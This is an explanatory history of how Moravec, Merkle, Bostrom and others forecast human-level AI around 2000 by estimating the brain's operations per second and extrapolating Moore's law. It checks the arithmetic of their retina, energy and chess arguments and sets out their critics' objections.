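# Moore's law and the computing power of the brain: how forecasts of human-level AI were argued around 2000

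## Moore's law, operations per second and the form of the forecasts

Between about 1988 and 2005, a small group of roboticists, philosophers and futurists tried to predict when human-level artificial intelligence would arrive, meaning a machine that can match people at reasoning in general and not just at one task such as chess. They mostly did this by estimating how many elementary calculations the human brain performs each second, comparing that with the computers of the day, and projecting when growth in computing power would close the gap. They usually cited Moore's law for this growth, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Most of their dates for sufficient hardware fell between 2000 and 2030.

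### The forecasters and their readers

Hans Moravec worked at the Robotics Institute of Carnegie Mellon University. Ray Kurzweil was an inventor, Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and science fiction writer, and Ralph Merkle was a computer scientist interested in molecular machinery. Nick Bostrom was a young philosopher at the London School of Economics, Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was a self-taught writer on AI.

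They shared an audience in the transhumanist movement, whose members want people to be free to use technology to live longer and extend their mental and physical abilities. According to Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the movement took its 1990s shape in California. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 ("extropy" was coined as the opposite of entropy) and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute ran conferences, but Bostrom thinks its Extropians email list probably mattered more. He says the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", but the best were ahead of anything in print. In early 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give the subject a more academic footing.

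The *Journal of Transhumanism*, which later became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, followed within weeks. Its first issue carried Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Bostrom circulated the abstract on 23 March in a post headed *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998) and invited readers to forward it to other lists. Bostrom's own forecast came out the same year in a futures-studies journal. Merkle's had appeared in 1989 in *Foresight Update*, a publication of the nanotechnology group that Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded. Moravec and Kurzweil also wrote popular books, which reached far more people than any of these publications. None of these outlets was a journal of neuroscience or computer engineering, the two fields from which the forecasters took their numbers.

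### Counting operations

The forecasters measured speed in operations per second, or ops, where an operation is one elementary step such as adding two numbers. Kurzweil wrote cps, for calculations per second, and Moravec used MIPS, for millions of instructions per second. Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is therefore 10^14 ops, a one followed by fourteen zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand.

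Moravec illustrates the scale with thirty years of experience in computer vision. A machine with 1 MIPS can track a white line on a mottled background, one with 10 MIPS can follow a complicated grey patch, as cruise missiles do, and one with 100 MIPS can follow a road. He puts the power available to a typical AI program in 1998 at 500 MIPS, or 5 × 10^8 ops. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 reached 1.5 × 10^12 ops, according to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998).

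Ops are a crude unit even for computers. Kopp (2000) points out in *Moore's Law* that how fast a machine solves a given problem depends on its internal design, memory, disks and operating system, and on the compiler that translated the program, as well as on the processor. Instructions are not all equivalent either. The chip in the first IBM personal computers took about twelve clock ticks to carry out one instruction, while processors of around 2000 could carry out three or more in a single tick.

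The difficulty is worse with brains, because a brain does not execute instructions. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, thought that neither MIPS nor megaflops (millions of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second) really suited the brain, and suggested counting the operations of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Moravec instead rated any creature or device by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. By that definition, a figure for the brain describes a computer doing the brain's job, so it depends on how efficient the program is. A program that imitates every neuron needs far more operations than one that reproduces only the combined effect of groups of a thousand neurons.

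Forecasters discussed memory less than speed. Moravec observed that computers have historically had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and Bostrom used the same ratio to conclude that speed was the quantity to track.

### What Moore said in 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor when the magazine *Electronics* asked him to predict the next ten years of his industry. Integrated circuits, or chips, which put many transistors and other components on a single piece of silicon, were only a few years old. They generally cost more than the same circuits assembled from separate parts, and the main customer was the military. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that chips would become the cheaper way to build electronics.

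Moore's argument was about manufacturing cost. Adding components to a simple chip lowers the cost of each one, because the silicon and its package cost about the same however many components they hold. Past a certain number, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number in between, which Moore put at 50 in 1965. He wrote that this number had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year", saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, and projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

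Moore's graph started from a single transistor in 1959, and sixteen annual doublings from there give 65,536 components. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that the latest point on the graph was a device with about sixty components that was still in the Fairchild laboratory. He was therefore projecting a thousandfold increase over ten years from six years of data. By his own account, he did not expect the projection to be precise and wanted to make a point about cheapness.

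Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, found that the most complex chips had kept roughly to the line, and split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines on the chip had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these give a factor of 640, which leaves a factor of about 100 to reach the total growth of 65,000. Moore credited the remainder to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning that designers had learned to waste less space on the chip. Little wasted space remained, so he thought cleverness could yield at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to "a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade.

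That figure also roughly follows from his numbers. A factor of 640 is a little over nine doublings, and nine doublings in sixteen years is one every 21 months, which Moore rounded up. He had expected a new kind of memory chip to keep the yearly doubling going for a few more years, but the chip lost data when stray radiation hit it, and the slower pace began immediately.

Moore had also changed which chip he was describing, from the one with the cheapest components in 1965 to the most complex one that anyone could sell in 1975. In his history of the law, Mollick (2006) regards it as several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. He thinks the public impression of a single, steady law owes much to two 1977 articles by Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel with Moore. Noyce reprinted Moore's graph without explaining that it showed only chips near the limit of what was possible.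 Moore had plotted nothing for 1965 to 1968, when few products came close to that limit.

### How "18 months" and "computing power" came in

Moore never gave the 18-month doubling time that most people associate with him. "I never said 18 months," he said in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* in September 1997. *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003) reports that at a conference in 2003 he attributed the figure to David House, an Intel executive. House had reasoned in the 1970s that if the number of components on a chip doubles every two years and the clock also gets faster, computer performance should double in less than two years. The 18-month figure was later applied to the number of transistors, which is what Moore had been counting, and by 2000 Kopp gave a doubling of transistors every 18 months as the essential content of Moore's rule.

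The quantity said to double also changed. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi distinguishes three extensions of the law, all of which kept the 18-month doubling time. Bill Gates applied it in 1997 to the processing power of a chip, others applied it to computing power in general, and by 2000 the economist Robert Gordon was applying it to the price of computing power. Each extension needs an assumption that the previous version didn't. Extra components increase a chip's processing power only if designers use them well. The power of a whole computer also depends on memory, disks and software, which may improve more slowly than the processor. Price depends on competition and demand.

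A processor's speed can increase without an increase in its number of components. Mollick gives the example of Intel's 486, which ran at 20 MIPS in 1989 and at 41 MIPS in 1991 with the same number of transistors.

For someone forecasting AI, the useful quantity is price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum will buy. To remove the ambiguity, Bostrom proposed that "Moore's law" should mean exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, since engineers might find ways to speed up computers other than shrinking transistors. He called this "basically the same idea", but it is a bigger change than that suggests. Moravec's graph of MIPS per $1,000 starts in 1900 with mechanical calculators, to which Moore's writing about the cost of etching silicon does not apply. Whether price-performance doubles regularly has to be established from the historical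 record of machines and prices, not from the accuracy of Moore's predictions about chip density.

The forecasters also disagreed on the rate of growth. Moravec read his graph as showing that computing power doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Over a decade, those rates would multiply computing power by 32, about 100 and about 1,000 respectively.

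### The waiting time

Stripped down, the forecasts have one form. Let R be the ops needed to match the brain, C the ops of a present-day machine, and D the doubling time in years. After t years the machine of the day will run at C × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to R and solving for t gives the wait:

t = D × log2(R/C)

The logarithm is simply the number of doublings that separate the machine from the brain. Suppose that $1,000 buys 10^9 ops today, that the brain's work takes 10^15, and that speed for the money doubles every 18 months. The machine is short by a factor of a million, which is 20 doublings, and 20 doublings take 30 years. With the same starting machine, other assumptions give these waits:

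| Brain estimate R | Doublings needed | Wait if D = 1 year | Wait if D = 1.5 years | Wait if D = 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^12 ops | 10 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 10^15 ops | 20 | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
| 10^18 ops | 30 | 30 years | 45 years | 60 years |

Much of the forecasters' confidence came from how little even a large error about the brain's computing power would change the predicted date. A thousandfold error amounts to ten doublings, which take 10 years if computing power doubles yearly and 20 if it doubles every two years. Bostrom made the same point about a tenfold error, which he said would "merely add three to five years". That is right for the doubling times of 12 and 18 months he was using, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings.

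The formula is much more sensitive to errors in D, because D multiplies the whole wait. With 20 doublings to go, lengthening the doubling time from 18 months to two years adds ten years, about as much as a hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power. So it matters that different speakers used "Moore's law" to mean a doubling time of 12, 18 or 24 months.

The choice of C also matters. The 1997 supercomputer Bostrom cited was about 3,000 times faster than the 500 MIPS that Moravec assumed an ordinary AI program had in 1998. That gap is between eleven and twelve doublings, or about 17 years at 18 months each. Two people who agreed on everything else could differ by that much if one asked when the best machine in the world would match a brain and the other asked when a research group could afford a machine that did.

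### Four premises

Any date that comes out of the formula rests on four premises.

1. The figure for the brain is roughly right. The arithmetic tolerates large errors here, which is fortunate, because the two estimates that Bostrom used lay a factor of a thousand apart. It does not help if ops are the wrong way to measure a brain in the first place.

2. Computing power grows exponentially, at the assumed rate. Most of the forecasters took this from published graphs or from common knowledge in the industry. Tuomi denied it outright, arguing that the law had never held in any of its usual versions.

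3. The growth lasts until the wait is over. Bostrom himself doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years, and the middle row of the table needs at least twenty. Moore told the 2003 conference that another decade was "probably straightforward" and that no physical quantity can grow exponentially forever. He also thought the law had become partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip makers knew the curve and spent whatever they had to in order to stay on it. That is a reason to expect the growth to persist while the spending pays, and no reason to expect it afterwards.

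4. Hardware is what AI lacks. The formula gives a date for brain-equivalent hardware, a computer with the brain's speed and memory, whatever software it runs. To turn this into a date for AI, one has to believe that the programs will arrive at about the same time. Bostrom treated software as a separate problem and gave separate reasons for optimism about it. Moravec made the stronger claim, writing in *Power and Presence* (1998) that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". Robin Hanson, a regular in the same circles, challenged him on it that March, in a discussion of the paper on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). If progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, Hanson observed, then one could speed up AI greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the others.

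## Hans Moravec: scaling up from the retina

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power three times, each estimate ten times the one before: 10^12 ops in the 1970s, 10^13 in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and 10^14 in his 1998 paper and *Robot* (1999). He based the two later estimates on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

### A factor of a million

In the 1970s Moravec was a doctoral student at Stanford, trying to get a wheeled robot called the Stanford Cart to steer around obstacles using a television camera. His computer was a PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories, which executed about a million instructions per second and took several minutes to process each picture. He concluded that AI's main problem was its computers. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued that they were about a million times too slow, a figure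 he reached in two ways.

Moravec began with vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye takes in about ten images a second. He assumed that the brain's visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina, and that it is a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells needed for one simple operation, such as finding edges. The visual system would then apply 10,000 such operations per second, each to a whole million-point image. A PDP-10 running carefully written code needed 160 seconds for one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He cut this figure by a factor of about ten, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of the picture.

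In his other calculation, Moravec assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to switch once a millisecond, which gives 40 × 10^12 bits per second. He rated the PDP-10 by how many different states it could reach in a given time, and got about 8.5 × 10^6 bits per second. The ratio is nearly five million, which he called "about a million". It compares the fastest rate at which neurons could conceivably switch with a corrected figure for the computer, so it is closer to an upper limit on the brain's computing power than to a measurement of it.

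In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his earlier estimate was a million PDP-10s, or 10^12 ops, and that people thought it "horribly pessimistic".

He was still optimistic about closing the gap. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a revised version of the essay, Moravec (1976) showed the price of a transistor falling tenfold every five years. He expected cheap microprocessors to speed this up, making computing a thousand times cheaper in ten years. He estimated that $1,000 already bought a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. A million dollars would therefore buy a thousand of them immediately and the equivalent of a million in a decade, "putting human equivalence within reach" by the late 1980s.

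That forecast failed partly because its starting price was too low. Moravec's 1998 paper puts the cost of 1 MIPS at $1,000 in 1990, but he had thought that $1,000 would buy nearly as much computing power around 1976. He had also counted on somebody paying for the machine. In 1974 he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme that would wire together a million microprocessors for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he expected no such project, and thought that an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce the machine in about twenty years.

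### McCarthy's objection

Moravec's adviser was John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. According to Moravec, McCarthy believed that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. In his notes on Moravec's essay, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster. He also thought that the computers of 1976, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision". But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in computing power.

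McCarthy also argued from Moravec's own estimate. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one image in about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and the newer KL-10 would need only about nine hours. Moravec had written that "known brute force solutions" existed for most AI problems. McCarthy called this "simply false" and argued that if such a solution existed for vision, it should be possible to demonstrate it on a single still picture.

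This is a good objection, because a slow computer running the right program should be slow but still intelligent. Moravec's essay contains a partial answer. He often needed tens of images to judge a change to his program, which took hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, stretching a run to days or weeks, so he couldn't try them. He compared AI to flight, where designers struggled to get underpowered aircraft off the ground and worked out the finer points of aerodynamics once they had engines to experiment with: "With enough power anything will fly." On this account, fast hardware speeds up the search for the right program. That is easier to defend than the claim that the programs already exist, but it leaves open how long the search will take once the hardware is there.

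McCarthy (2007) held to his view in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, writing that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". If a computer needed a great deal of computation to match a person at a task, he took this as proof that its designers did not understand the task. If he was right, no estimate of the brain's speed can predict when human-level AI will arrive. Moravec has since won some converts. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes a computer vision researcher who came to agree with the 1976 essay after a simple system with far more computing power beat his own carefully designed ones in 2021.

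### From the retina to the brain

Moravec redid the calculation more carefully for *Mind Children*. He used the retina to estimate how many computer instructions would match the work of a given amount of nerve tissue, because neuroscientists understood it better than almost any other piece of nervous tissue and robot vision programs did some of the same work. The 1998 version goes as follows.

1. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports on one patch of the image, indicating an edge or a movement there. That makes a million detections per image.
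2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so an image takes 100 million instructions.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second. Matching it takes 10^9 ops, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain takes 10^14 ops, or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec took the figure of 100 instructions from his experience writing such programs, and it had held fairly steady. His 1976 timing of 160 seconds for a million points works out to about 160 instructions per point. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) raised the figure to "a few hundred", which would make the retina equivalent to several thousand MIPS, though he kept using just over 1,000.

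Moravec's multiplier for the whole brain was much less settled. According to his 2004 account, in 1988 he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. But neuron numbers can't fully explain the 1988 figure. His 1998 paper gives 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, which would give 10^12.

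Moravec's figure of 100,000 for the ratio of brain volume to retina volume doesn't quite follow from his description of the retina either. He calls it "less than a centimeter square and a half-millimeter thick". A full square centimetre of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain is 30,000 times as large. Since he wrote "less than", the ratio is at least 30,000, but it would reach 100,000 only if the retina covered about a third of a square centimetre.

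The human retina is far bigger than that. It covers about 11 square centimetres and is roughly a quarter of a millimetre thick, so its volume is about 0.27 cubic centimetres, and the brain is only about 5,500 times as large. In 2000 Moravec left out the light-sensitive cells and counted only the circuitry that processes the image, which he described as a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick. Leaving out these cells is reasonable, since they do not detect edges, but the patch is still too small because the million fibres in his first step come from the whole retina.

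| Retina used for the comparison | Volume in cubic centimetres | Brain volume divided by retina volume | Resulting estimate for the brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec's 1998 description, at its largest | 0.05 | 30,000 | 3 × 10^13 ops |
| Moravec's 2000 description, as a round patch | 0.03 | 48,000 | 5 × 10^13 ops |
| Measured area and full thickness | 0.27 | 5,500 | 5 × 10^12 ops |
| Measured area, circuitry only | 0.11 | 14,000 | 1.4 × 10^13 ops |

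With the measured sizes, the retina method gives an estimate close to the 1988 figure and about 7 to 18 times smaller than the 1998 one. This makes little difference to the forecast, because a factor of 18 is a little over four doublings, and correcting it makes the date only four to eight years earlier.

Moravec's more important assumption was that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina, which Anders Sandberg disputed. Much of the brain's volume is long-distance wiring, which the retina mostly lacks. On the other hand, a large neuron with thousands of connections may do more computing than a small one in the eye. Moravec called this step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". His total allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He thought that was probably too few to simulate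 a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. He was relying on future programs to handle memory, language and planning as efficiently as his own detected edges.

### Deep Blue

Moravec thought that computer chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined 200 million positions per second on 256 chips designed only for chess. Chess programs on ordinary computers need about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have to run at 3.2 × 10^12 ops to match that speed. Moravec rounded this to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov, "probably the best human player ever", could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why he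 and Deep Blue were about equal.

Moravec had no independent way of knowing Kasparov's efficiency. He got the figure of one-thirtieth by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the brain estimate he wanted to check. If he had estimated 10^13 operations per second for the brain from the retina, the efficiency would have been about a third, and if he had estimated 10^16, it would have been about one in 3,000. Either could have seemed plausible for a brain that evolved to do other things. By Moravec's own numbers, such efficiencies can vary widely. He rates a person's ability to do general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one operation per second, which is less than a hundred-trillionth of the power he assigns to the brain.

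At most, the match could show that Kasparov's brain is capable of at least 3 × 10^12 ops, if playing at his level requires that much. But that figure, 16,000 instructions for each of 200 million positions per second, describes Deep Blue's way of playing chess, and Kasparov played differently. McCarthy expected that a better understanding of how people play would lead to human-level chess programs that do far less computation. So Deep Blue does not confirm the figure of 10^14, and it rules out much lower ones only if playing at Kasparov's level requires about as much computation as Deep Blue did, an assumption McCarthy rejected.

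### Memory

Moravec also estimated the brain's memory from its synapses, where he thought most of it was stored. A synapse can settle into a number of distinguishable states, "lets say one byte's worth". With 100 trillion synapses, the brain would hold 10^14 bytes, or 100 million megabytes, which is one megabyte for each of its estimated 100 million MIPS.

Moravec had observed the same ratio, about one byte of memory for each calculation per second, in computers from the earliest electronic machines, with a few thousand of each, to the supercomputers of 1990, with a billion of each. At this ratio, a computer takes about one second to run through its whole memory once.

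Moravec's best example is the Apple Macintosh, which kept the same half-MIPS speed through several models while its memory grew. The original 1984 model had an eighth of a megabyte, so it could go through its memory in a quarter of a second. It felt fast but could run only small programs. The next model had half a megabyte and took one second, which he thought tolerable. At one megabyte, or two seconds, the machine "verged on slow", and at four megabytes, or eight seconds, it was intolerable. He argued that customers keep the ratio of speed to memory steady by asking which of the two they should spend their next dollar on.

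That explains why computers built for people follow the rule. Moravec noted exceptions among machines that work on other timescales, such as audio processors, which have many MIPS per megabyte, and time-lapse security cameras, which have many megabytes per MIPS. The brain's agreement with the rule is weaker evidence than it looks, because he simply assumed one byte per synapse when estimating its memory and understated the size of the retina when estimating its computing power.

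### The date for a $1,000 machine

The fastest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million within a decade. He didn't think anyone would use them for AI, because they cost tens of millions of dollars and were needed for physics problems. He saw no point in using one to imitate a single person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Humanlike machines would make economic sense, he thought, once their computers cost about $1,000, so he asked when that sum would buy 100 million MIPS.

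Moravec extended his graph of MIPS per $1,000, which covered 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. Mechanical calculators had improved on hand calculation a thousandfold by 1940, and from 1940 to 1980 the computing available at a given cost rose a millionfold. Nordhaus's economic history of computer performance, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), found average growth of 55 per cent a year between 1940 and 2001, or a doubling about every 19 months.

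The 1998 paper predicted that computers "suitable for humanlike robots" would arrive in the 2020s and that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. Looking back in 2004, Moravec gave the date as about 2030. In *Mind Children* he had predicted 10 million MIPS for $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030. His later target required ten times the computing for a tenth of the money. That hundredfold increase in computing per dollar takes ten years at 18 months per doubling, yet the date had barely moved. He attributed this to the faster fall in prices during the 1990s.

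The formula from the previous section gives the doubling time that Moravec's dates require. His writings suggest three starting points: 1 MIPS for a $1,000 machine in 1990, 500 MIPS available to an AI program in 1998, and about 100 MIPS for a personal computer in 1999, implied by his remark that such machines were a million times too weak.

| Starting point | Doublings to 100 million MIPS | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
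| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 MIPS in 1990 | 26.6 | 2017 | 2030 | 2043 |
| 500 MIPS in 1998 | 17.6 | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 100 MIPS in 1999 | 19.9 | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |

Moravec's dates match the 18-month column. Yet he wrote that the machines would appear in the 2020s "at the present rate", which he gave as a doubling every 12 months. That rate would produce them between 2016 and 2019. He even saw hints of further acceleration in the graph, and he dismissed the engineers who expected chip progress to end. His published forecast was thus about a decade more cautious than his own assumptions. With the two-year doubling that had been normal before 1980, human-equivalent computers costing $1,000 would arrive between 2033 and 2043.

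### Lizards, mice and monkeys

Moravec applied the same conversion rate to animals, which gave him forecasts for machines well short of human level. At 1,000 instructions per neuron per second, a housefly's 100,000 neurons are equivalent to 100 MIPS. A gram of nerve tissue is equivalent to about 50,000 MIPS, so a goldfish's 0.1-gram brain is equivalent to about 5,000 MIPS.

Moravec then compared robots with animals. Around 1950 the psychologist William Grey Walter built electronic "tortoises" with two vacuum-tube amplifiers each. They moved around a lighted hutch and went inside to recharge when their batteries ran low. Moravec compared them to bacteria. By 1980 the Stanford Cart, with a computer of about 1 MIPS, could cross a 30-metre obstacle course in five hours, a performance he called sluglike. In the early 1990s robots with 10 MIPS mapped corridors as they drove, and he compared these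 to the tiniest fish or a middling insect. His own robots of 2000 had 1,000 MIPS and built detailed three-dimensional maps of a room, and he compared them to guppies.

Moravec also used the comparison to make an argument about software. Natural intelligence evolved in small steps, each producing an animal that could survive, so engineers should be able to proceed without a great theory, in small steps that each produce a robot someone would buy. He calculated that the memory of large computers had grown as much in each decade as the largest nervous systems had in every hundred million years, which is ten million times faster. The calculation compares the size of memories with the size of brains by matching one bit to one neuron, which he admitted was arbitrary. It shows that hardware was growing quickly, but gives no reason to think that programs were improving at the same pace.

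From this he projected four generations of "universal robots", which could be programmed for many kinds of physical work, as personal computers are for office work. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for Scientific American, he dated the lizardlike generation to 2010 and machines with human intellectual abilities to 2040. He had given each generation about a decade in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1995), which implies dates of about 2020 and 2030 for the two generations in between.

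| Generation | Comparable animal | MIPS | Date | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Lizard | 5,000 | 2010 | Simple chores, handled only as programmed |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | About 2020 | Learning from rewards and penalties |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | About 2030 | Rehearsing actions in a simulation of the world |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million | 2040 | Abstract reasoning |

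A second-generation robot would have several ways of doing each step of a job, and built-in signals would reward it for results such as finishing quickly and penalise it for results such as breaking something. A third-generation robot would try out actions in an internal simulation, which would include the weight and texture of objects, what people use them for, and what those people want. The fourth generation would combine that simulation with the kind of reasoning program AI researchers had been writing since the 1950s. Those programs manipulated symbols that meant nothing until a person interpreted them, but a robot could connect the symbols to the objects in its simulation, and so to the world.

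Moravec's schedule for robots doesn't fit well with his view that computing power sets the pace. Going from 5,000 MIPS in 2010 to 100 million in 2040 takes 14.3 doublings, or one every 25 months. That is about half the speed he reported for the 1990s. He also expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, at least ten years ahead of the robots that would need it. Software development presumably accounts for some of that gap, since he thought the simulators alone would take "thousands of programmers".

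Forecasts made in stages can be checked early. Moravec accepted this in *Rise of the Robots*, writing that if he was wrong about computing power, people would eventually find animal or human skills that robots could not manage even with enough of it. His date for the first generation soon began to move later. *The Universal Robot* (1991) predicted that a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade should make reptile-like robots possible. *The Age of Robots* (1993) predicted them between 2000 and 2010, with 1,000 MIPS. Computers reached that speed on schedule, and Moravec had a 1,000-MIPS machine in his laboratory by 2000. By then, however, he was comparing 1,000 MIPS to a guppy and had raised his estimate for a lizard to 5,000. In *Robots*, a talk that year, he predicted universal robots in 2020, with tens of thousands of MIPS. Moravec (2003) kept the date of 2020, put the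 lizard at 10,000 MIPS, and tripled the requirement for a humanlike robot to 300 million MIPS, which he thought might be available within fifty years.

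## Ralph Merkle and Anders Sandberg: estimates from energy and neuron counts

Moravec's estimate depends on the retina being typical of the brain. Ralph Merkle wanted a limit that would hold whatever the brain's circuits were doing, so he based one on its energy supply. Every nerve impulse uses energy, so a fixed supply limits how many impulses the brain can produce per second. Merkle, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, posted the calculation to the newsgroup sci.nanotech in June 1989, two months before *Foresight Update* printed it.

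### The cost of a nerve impulse

A neuron sends impulses along a fibre called an axon. Many axons have an insulating fatty sheath, myelin, with a gap about every millimetre, and the impulse jumps from gap to gap. Merkle treated each stretch of axon as a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. Each impulse discharges it, and the cell must then recharge it.

1. The bare membrane at a gap has an area of about 30 square micrometres, which gives it a capacitance of 3 × 10^-13 farads.
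2. The insulated stretch is 500 times as long but has 250 times less capacitance per unit of area, so it adds twice as much again. The total is 9 × 10^-13 farads.
3. The voltage is 0.11 volts. Of this, 0.06 is the resting voltage across the membrane and 0.05 is the effect of there being more sodium outside the cell than inside.
4. The stored energy is half the capacitance times the voltage squared, or about 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump.
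5. The brain uses about 25 watts. Merkle rounded this down to 10, because much of it does not go into computing. Ten joules per second divided by 5 × 10^-15 joules gives 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

Merkle meant this figure as an upper limit. He had assumed small gaps, and he noted that thicker fibres and fibres without myelin use more energy, so the brain can send fewer impulses with the energy it has. He thought the figure was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

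### From millimetres to synapses

A jump only moves a signal along, so Merkle had to convert jumps into synapse operations to compare his result with other estimates. For that he needed the average distance between synapses. Neuroscience textbooks did not normally give this figure, so he inferred it from vision. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. A synapse delays a signal by about one millisecond, so the signal can pass at most 100 synapses in that time. It probably travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. This gives one synapse per millimetre, and so one synapse operation per jump.

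This is the weakest step in the article. Merkle reached 100 synapses by assuming that synaptic delays filled the whole interval. If the signal passed only ten, the spacing would be ten millimetres and his total for the brain would be ten times smaller. He also followed a single signal along a single route, but a real axon branches, and an impulse travels down every branch to thousands of synapses. The brain uses energy on all of these branches. He therefore needed the average length of axon per synapse, which cannot be one millimetre. Merkle put the number of synapses at 10^15, which at that spacing would take a billion kilometres of axon. Even if the axon were only a thousandth of a millimetre thick, it would fill about 800 litres, some 500 times the volume of the brain.

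Synapses must therefore sit much closer together, which would raise the ceiling on synapse operations. But the fine branches that carry many of them often lack myelin and use more energy per millimetre, which would lower it. These errors seem to have roughly cancelled. In a later essay, *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg repeats a calculation he heard from the physicist Karlheinz Meier, in which an impulse uses about 10^-10 joules and transmitting it across one synapse uses another 10^-14. If 100 billion neurons each fire once a second into a total of 10^15 synapses, the impulses use ten watts and the synapses another ten. The total of twenty watts is about what the brain consumes. In this calculation the brain performs 10^15 synapse operations per second, half of Merkle's maximum.

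### Merkle's cross-checks and his range

Merkle checked his result against a simple synapse count. If 10^15 synapses each handle ten impulses per second, the brain performs 10^16 synapse operations per second. He described the energy estimate as "only slightly smaller", but the synapse count is five times as large as that estimate, which he had presented as an upper bound. The assumed firing rate probably explains the discrepancy. According to Sandberg's essay, neurons averaging more than about three impulses per second would use more energy than the brain normally consumes. The energy method can therefore also be used to check the firing rates assumed in synapse counts.

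He also redid Moravec's retina calculation. He assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 100 signals per second, rather than Moravec's ten, which gave 10^10 additions per second for the retina. He then scaled this up by the number of neurons, using a textbook range of 10^10 to 10^12 for the brain, compared with 10^8 for the retina, and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain.

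Merkle concluded that the brain's "raw computational power" lies between 10^13 and 10^16 ops. The upper figure is in synapse operations, while the lower is based on the additions a computer would need to do the retina's work. Merkle was not surprised that the brain performs fewer additions than synapse operations, since an addition seems the more powerful operation.

Merkle was less careful when he compared the brain with future machines. He expected nanotechnology to produce a desktop computer capable of 10^25 gate operations per second, and wrote that it could have the abilities of a billion to a trillion people. Those numbers are 10^25 divided by the two ends of his range for the brain. But a gate operation is the switching of one logic gate, and a single addition takes many of them.

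### Sandberg's comments on Moravec

Sandberg commented on Moravec's paper in March 1998. His remarks and Moravec's replies appear with Robin Hanson's comments in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Sandberg thought the estimates of the brain's capacity "fairly robust", but he objected to much of the reasoning behind Moravec's own.

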